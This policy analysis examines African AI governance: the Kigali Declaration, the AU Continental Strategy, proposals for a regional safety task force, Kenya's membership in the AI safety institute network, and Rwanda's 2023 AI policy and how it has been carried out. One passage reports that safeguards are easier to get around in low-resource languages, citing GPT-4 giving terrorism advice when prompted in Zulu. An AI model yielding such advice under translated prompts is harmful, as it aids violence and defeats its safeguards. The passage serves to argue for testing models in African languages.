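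There is no sign that anyone has appointed the panel. It is separate from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members are listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Okolo said at the roundtable that African representation on the international panel was better than expected. African scientists are therefore contributing to a global assessment of AI, but this does not replace a panel that works mainly on African evidence.

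The most specific protections in the Declaration concern data. The signatories promised encryption standards, compliance with national data protection laws, and strong cybersecurity for regional data centres. The Continental Strategy defines safety narrowly, largely as protection against intruders and breaches, and these commitments cover a fair part of safety in that sense. They offer much less protection against a model that gives dangerous advice or a government that uses a secure system for surveillance.

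The governance commitments mostly involve sharing experience. A continent-wide platform would offer policy toolkits and information about regulatory sandboxes, and literacy programmes would teach citizens about the risks of AI. A sandbox can improve safety if the regulator watches closely and publishes what goes wrong. It can also serve mainly to get products to market faster, and the Declaration doesn't specify which purpose takes priority.

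The text that AI Expo Africa reproduces contains no risk classes, safety body, incident reporting or provision on military AI. The word "safety" does not appear, and "safe" appears only once, in a description of the AI economy that the $60 billion fund is supposed to create.

### Did the signatories dilute the Continental Strategy?

The Kigali Declaration can be read as watering down the African Union's approach to risk. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* comes close to saying so when it credits the African Union with a commitment to AI safety and remarks that the Declaration "mentioned little" about it. The paper's co-authors include people close to both texts. Rachel Adams is a listed contributor to the Continental Strategy, and another co-author is a researcher at Qhala, which helped to facilitate the Declaration.

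A more charitable reading is that such a short statement did not need to repeat the Continental Strategy because it already refers national policies to that strategy. The summit did not cancel the African Union's proposals. Many of these were tasks for the AU Commission, which did not need a second mandate for work such as organising a conference.

The charitable reading is plausible for national rules, because a government that follows the Continental Strategy in its own policy would have to consider oversight, redress and registers whether or not the Declaration mentions them. It doesn't explain well why the Declaration omits the safety centre, the ethics board and the annual conference, since aligning national policies would not create a continental institution. The signatories endorsed other new continental bodies, including the Africa AI Council and the Scientific Panel, and went well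 beyond the African Union on computing power and procurement, so lack of space is not a good explanation for leaving safety out. They didn't weaken any existing commitment, but they gave safety a lower priority.

### The proposal for a safety task force

A month after the summit, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) suggested in a Brookings Institution brief, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, that the Africa AI Council fill the gap in two steps. It should first convene a temporary working group of African safety experts, who would develop a common regional position and could represent the Council abroad. It should then prescribe the creation of a permanent task force to check that models used in Africa meet safety standards and to study how AI's risks appear in particular countries.

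The proponents of a regional body argued for it largely because AI was advancing quickly and expertise was scarce. Recommendations for building national AI governance often allow 12 to 24 months or more, which they considered too slow. They argued that by pooling specialists, African states could protect themselves while their own institutions caught up. They also thought the working group could start at once, because enough African experts already existed, and that the task force could build on centres such as the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute.

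They also argued that safety measures designed elsewhere may fail in Africa. Language models had performed worse in African languages than in English and produced more false claims. Users could also get around safeguards more easily in languages with little training data. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the example does not show how current models behave in Zulu. It is still a good reason to test each new model in African languages, which a regional task force could do.

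The choice of host is less convincing, because a task force under an advisory council could test models and publish the results but could not keep an unsafe product off the market. It would also have to examine models from Google and Microsoft, whose executives sit on the Council. Wiaterek and colleagues asked for the working group to have enough independence to collaborate widely, but a body that judges commercial products would need stronger protection for its independence.

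Neither proposal appears to have been taken up by December 2026. In 2025, Smart Africa sought members for the Council's six working groups, none of which was about safety. The closest was the governance group, which iAfrica describes as covering regulation, standards, policy frameworks and ethics. Wolfenden's report on the Council's first in-person meeting in March 2026 does not mention a safety group or task force either. The governance group could still take up safety, and this might be the easiest way to start because the Council would not have to create a new group.

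### Kenya and the network of safety institutes

Wiaterek and colleagues also cited "Africa's exclusion" from discussions at the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which governments cooperate on testing advanced AI. As worded, this was wrong, because Kenya joined the network at its launch in San Francisco in November 2024, with Thigo as its representative. Kenya was the only African member, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*.

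Kenya has remained a member of the network through a change of name and emphasis. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, still lists Kenya among the network's ten members.

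The complaint is partly fair. The European Union is a member of the network but the African Union is not, so no member represents Africa as a whole. Kenya also appears to have joined without a dedicated safety institute, based on what Segun and colleagues found the following year. AISI's account of the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul highlights papers by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes, but none from Kenya.

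Membership still has practical value. In Seoul the network completed guidance for independent evaluators on choosing tests, bringing out a model's full abilities, and making results comparable. An African university could use this guidance to test models in Swahili or Hausa if it had access to the models and enough computing power. But the other 54 members of the African Union have no seat in the network, so they can influence the next round of guidance only if Kenya consults them.

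## Rwanda's 2023 policy and other national strategies

Rwanda's cabinet approved the National AI Policy on 20 April 2023, 15 months before the African Union endorsed the Continental Strategy and almost two years before the Kigali summit. According to the African Union, Mauritius published an AI strategy in 2018, and Algeria and Egypt adopted theirs in 2021. These earlier strategies make it hard to defend the claim in Access Partnership's *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy* that Rwanda was the first African country to design such a policy.

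The ICT ministry wrote the policy with the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA), whose remit includes telecommunications. They had support from C4IR Rwanda, the German development programme FAIR Forward and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. More than 120 people took part in eight workshops.

### Priority areas and the implementation plan

The public summary, Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *The National AI Policy*, has six priority areas. Three are "enablers" that AI development depends on, two are "accelerators" for putting AI to use, and one is a "safeguard". The 14 recommendations fall under these areas as follows:

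| Priority area | Role | Recommendations | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and AI literacy | Enabler | 4 | Professionals trained in data and AI |
| Infrastructure and computing | Enabler | 2 | Change in the cost of cloud services |
| Data | Enabler | 1 | Amount of open data ready for use in AI |
| Public sector | Accelerator | 3 | AI systems in use in government |
| Private sector | Accelerator | 2 | Venture capital invested in AI |
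| Ethical guidelines | Safeguard | 2 | Companies that evaluate products against the guidelines |

*Rwanda’s AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency* (Nkurunziza, 2026) reports that Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister, has said 70% of the policy is about skills. Skills are the largest of the six areas in the summary, but they account for only 21 of the 75 listed activities, or 28%. Counting the training sessions and workshops under other headings raises the share to about 40%. Ingabire may have been referring to the full policy or its budget.

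The implementation plan covers five financial years, from 2023/24 to 2027/28. Each activity has a lead institution, and each intended result has at least one indicator. The education ministry, for example, is responsible for adding AI to the school curriculum and training the teachers. If the training is late, a Rwandan member of parliament can therefore question a particular minister, whereas no one in particular is responsible for the Declaration's similar promise on curricula.

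The plan's summary contains no target figures, so training even a few professionals would count as progress. The plan was also short of money from the start. In May 2023, allAfrica reported that the policy would cost $76.5 million over five years, of which at least $1.2 million, less than 2%, was already funded or budgeted.

### The ethical safeguard

The safeguard area centers on RURA's *Guidelines on the Ethical Development and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*. Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, lists the policy's five ethical principles in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026): beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. He considers explicability the hardest, because regulators can't apply it unless they understand how an AI system works.

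RURA leads six of the seven activities in this area:

- promoting the guidelines
- bringing sector regulators together to discuss versions for their own fields
- running regulatory sandboxes
- holding a yearly forum where companies and the public can raise problems with the guidelines
- issuing a revised version every three years
- applying for Rwanda to join international bodies on AI governance

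The ICT ministry leads the seventh, which adds AI ethics to the duties of the chief digital offices in ministries and agencies. The government also planned a network of ethics officers across public institutions.

This is more practical than the Declaration's single principle on safeguards. The sandboxes, for instance, are specifically for developing or evaluating products in line with the guidelines. But three years between revisions is a long time in this field. The indicators count how many companies and public institutions use the guidelines, which is weak evidence that anyone is better protected, because a company could evaluate its product, find a problem and still sell it.

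The policy also proposed a Responsible AI Office inside the ICT ministry, to open in the first year. The office would coordinate the plan, monitor progress, promote responsible AI and represent Rwanda abroad. It would therefore be judging a programme it also ran, under a minister with an interest in good results. The Rwandan summary describes no independent oversight bodies like those the African Union later called for.

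The Rwandan summary lists no activities on several other subjects in the Continental Strategy, including military AI, disinformation, gender equality, African languages, and AI's use of energy and water. Some of these gaps are understandable. An ICT ministry would not normally write rules for the army, and the cabinet approved the policy less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, so much of it was probably drafted before concern about generative AI surged. The lack of anything on gender is harder to explain, since the policy promises "inclusive AI".

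### Rwanda's aims and the Declaration

Rwanda's government wants the country to be "Africa's AI Lab and Responsible AI Champion". It also wants to host a continental "hyperscale" data centre, a very large facility like those the big cloud companies run. The planned steps include a feasibility study, land for the site and better internet connections. The indicator for this part of the plan is only a blueprint, so Rwanda could meet it without building anything.

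This fits the Declaration's plan for computing capacity in every region if the Rwandan site is one of several, but fits much less well if one site attracts most of the investment and customers. Rwanda's plan also puts less weight on African control, since the government intended to work with "global players" and help local companies use international cloud services.

Recruiting talent creates a similar tension. Rwanda planned special visas for skilled workers, a strategy to attract students from the region, and easier rules for graduates who want to stay. This may be good for Kigali, but a university in Burundi or Uganda could lose its best researchers. Rwanda's plan even counts Rwanda-trained professionals who go to work elsewhere as "skills export", while the African Union asks governments to keep talent in Africa.

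Some evidence beyond the similar headings suggests that Rwanda's policy shaped the Declaration. The World Economic Forum describes C4IR Rwanda as a key contributor to the national policy, and the same centre later co-hosted the summit and helped facilitate the Declaration. The policy makes C4IR Rwanda, the ICT ministry or both responsible for every activity on data. Rwanda also explicitly aimed to have influence abroad. The Responsible AI Office's tasks included incorporating the national plan into regional policies, and the government intended to share Rwandan views through platforms such as Smart Africa and the African Union.

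So Rwanda had the opportunity and the intention to influence the text, but it is less clear whether it did. None of the five documents cited in the Declaration's preamble is Rwandan, and headings such as skills, data and computing appear in most AI strategies. The Declaration also omits some of the more distinctive Rwandan ideas, including tax relief and grants for employers who retrain their staff, which C4IR Rwanda could easily have carried over if it had used the national policy as a template. Rwanda probably had more influence on whether there was a declaration than on its wording. Earlier drafts showing who proposed each commitment would be much better evidence.

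### What Rwanda has carried out

Rwanda has set up several of the institutions and rules in its plan. In June 2024 a ministry official, Victor Muvunyi, told The New Times that an AI office already existed, according to allAfrica. In May 2025 the cabinet approved a National Data Sharing Policy, under which public institutions exchange data through legally binding agreements. CIPIT's *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026) notes that the policy settled some uncertainty over whether institutions could share data without breaching the 2021 data protection law.

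The main programme for putting AI to use is the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which the ICT ministry set up with the Gates Foundation. Its projects include forecasting medical supplies, helping to diagnose problems in pregnancy and assessing pupils' learning. The hub has about 25 billion Rwandan francs from partners, according to The New Times' *Govt to set up National Artificial Intelligence Agency*. That is very roughly $17 million. Even if all of it counted towards the national policy, it would cover less than a quarter of the original estimate.

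There has been progress in training and research as well. Hanyurwimfura (2026), in *Advancing science through the development of artificial intelligence*, reports that the University of Rwanda has added AI courses and set up a high-performance computer for data analysis. He also finds that the country lacks enough computing power and specialists for large-scale AI research, and that weak enforcement and monitoring remain a barrier to responsible AI. (His chapter should be used with some care, since in places it calls the 2023 policy "forthcoming".)

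UNDP's April 2026 policy brief, *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation*, identifies much the same gaps: too few advanced specialists, fragmented data, expensive computing and little finance for startups. The brief recommends "operationalizing" the policy's implementation plan, nearly three years into the plan's five-year term. CIPIT did not find published results that track Rwanda's AI readiness over time, although the plan included an annual index. It concludes that the public record does not yet show how much effect the framework has had.

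On 8 June 2026 the cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency. The minister, Ingabire, explained that "readiness is not the same as delivery". In The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*, she added that several institutions were working on AI but none had a single mandate to drive it nationally. The Responsible AI Office was meant to have roughly that mandate. Her account suggests that an office inside one ministry had too little authority over the others, though she didn't put it that way.

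The agency takes over the AI office's responsibilities, according to iAfrica, while C4IR Rwanda continues its work on policy and regulation. President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials in October. One of them, Olivier Twagirayezu, spent five years at Smart Africa before running the AI Scaling Hub, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The agency's mandate includes ethics and safety, but also investment and commercialisation, and it is too new to have a track record.

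Rwanda still has no AI law. In his article for allAfrica, Mugisha points out that the five principles are policy commitments, not legal duties, and that the agency's power to compel anyone is unclear. He is especially concerned about machines that can injure people. Dealers in Rwanda already sell cars with self-driving hardware, although the authorities have not certified the self-driving features. He proposes a law that would require developers and users of high-risk systems to assess risks continuously.

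Banks are a partial exception. The National Bank of Rwanda's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2026) require financial institutions to keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess the impact of high-risk ones before using them. RURA's forum was intended to encourage sector-specific rules like these, although the central bank may have acted independently. The guidelines may also be the country's strongest AI safeguard, because banks have good reason to comply with their supervisor.

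### Testing the continental texts' influence

Rwanda had a national policy before there was any continental text to domesticate, so having a policy is weak evidence that a country has domesticated one. A better test is whether its government wrote something it would not have written without the continental texts. Comparing dates helps rule out some cases.

| National text | Date | Continental texts already in place |
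|---|---|---|
| Rwanda's policy | April 2023 | Neither |
| Kenya's strategy | March 2025 | Continental Strategy |
| Nigeria's strategy, current version | September 2025 | Both |
| Kenya's draft policy on AI and emerging technologies | July 2026 | Both |
| Gabon's draft | November 2026 | Both |

Kenya launched its strategy for 2025–2030 eight months after the Accra decision and shortly before the Kigali summit. It has three pillars (digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation) and four supporting themes (governance, talent, investment, and ethics and inclusion). Five of these seven headings closely match headings in the Declaration, which nobody had yet signed. Similar headings are therefore not reliable evidence of influence, in Rwanda's case as much as Kenya's.

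The Continental Strategy could have influenced Kenya, but the known background is mostly domestic. CIPIT describes consultations with Kenyan civil society, companies and universities, which followed two national plans for the digital economy. CIPIT presents the Continental Strategy as the current foundation of AI governance in the region, but does not trace any national provision back to it in the chapters on Kenya and Rwanda.

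Kenya's government wants its AI strategy to guard against privacy violations, bias, deepfakes and cyberattacks, all of which also concern the African Union. But the firmest protection is in Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, which predates the Continental Strategy by five years and lets people ask for a human to review an automated decision, for example on a credit score.

The newer Kenyan texts will be a better test of continental influence. The draft policy would create a National AI and Emerging Technologies Council to coordinate public institutions, and a separate AI bill has been before the Senate since February 2026. The bill has prompted a debate over whether to legislate before the government has finished the policy and seen how the strategy works. If the final texts included something as specific as the African Union's public registers of AI systems, the case for continental influence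 would be much stronger.

Nigeria's current strategy came after both continental texts, but the government had published a draft in August 2024, only weeks after the Accra decision. Much of the work must have been done before that decision, so Nigeria is a less clear case of domestication than it first appears. Material already in the draft could not have come from Kigali, so the most useful comparison would be between the draft and the 2025 version. Any additions that closely follow the Declaration could be a sign of influence.

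The number of national strategies has grown, but this is weak evidence too. In July 2024 the African Union counted six, in Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Kenya, Nigeria and Ethiopia bring the total to at least nine, and probably more. These three were among ten further countries that the African Union credited in 2024 with "significant steps" towards AI policies or institutions. They had started before the Continental Strategy took effect, so it may have sped them up but did not prompt them to begin.

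Others on that list have taken longer. South Africa published a policy framework in 2024 as a step towards a national policy. CIPIT reports that Tanzania and Uganda were still developing strategies in 2026. Both have used readiness assessments supported by UNESCO, which also gave technical support for the Continental Strategy. If their strategies end up resembling the African Union's, UNESCO's advice could be much of the reason.

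In Kigali in March 2026, ministers of the East African Community, a regional bloc, adopted their own declaration on AI. It supports national policies aligned with a regional framework and proposes a regional centre of excellence. A bloc smaller than the African Union may find it easier to agree on details and follow them up. But a ministry in Uganda or Tanzania now has both continental and regional texts to align with, and may reasonably decide to write the strategy it already wanted and cite them all.
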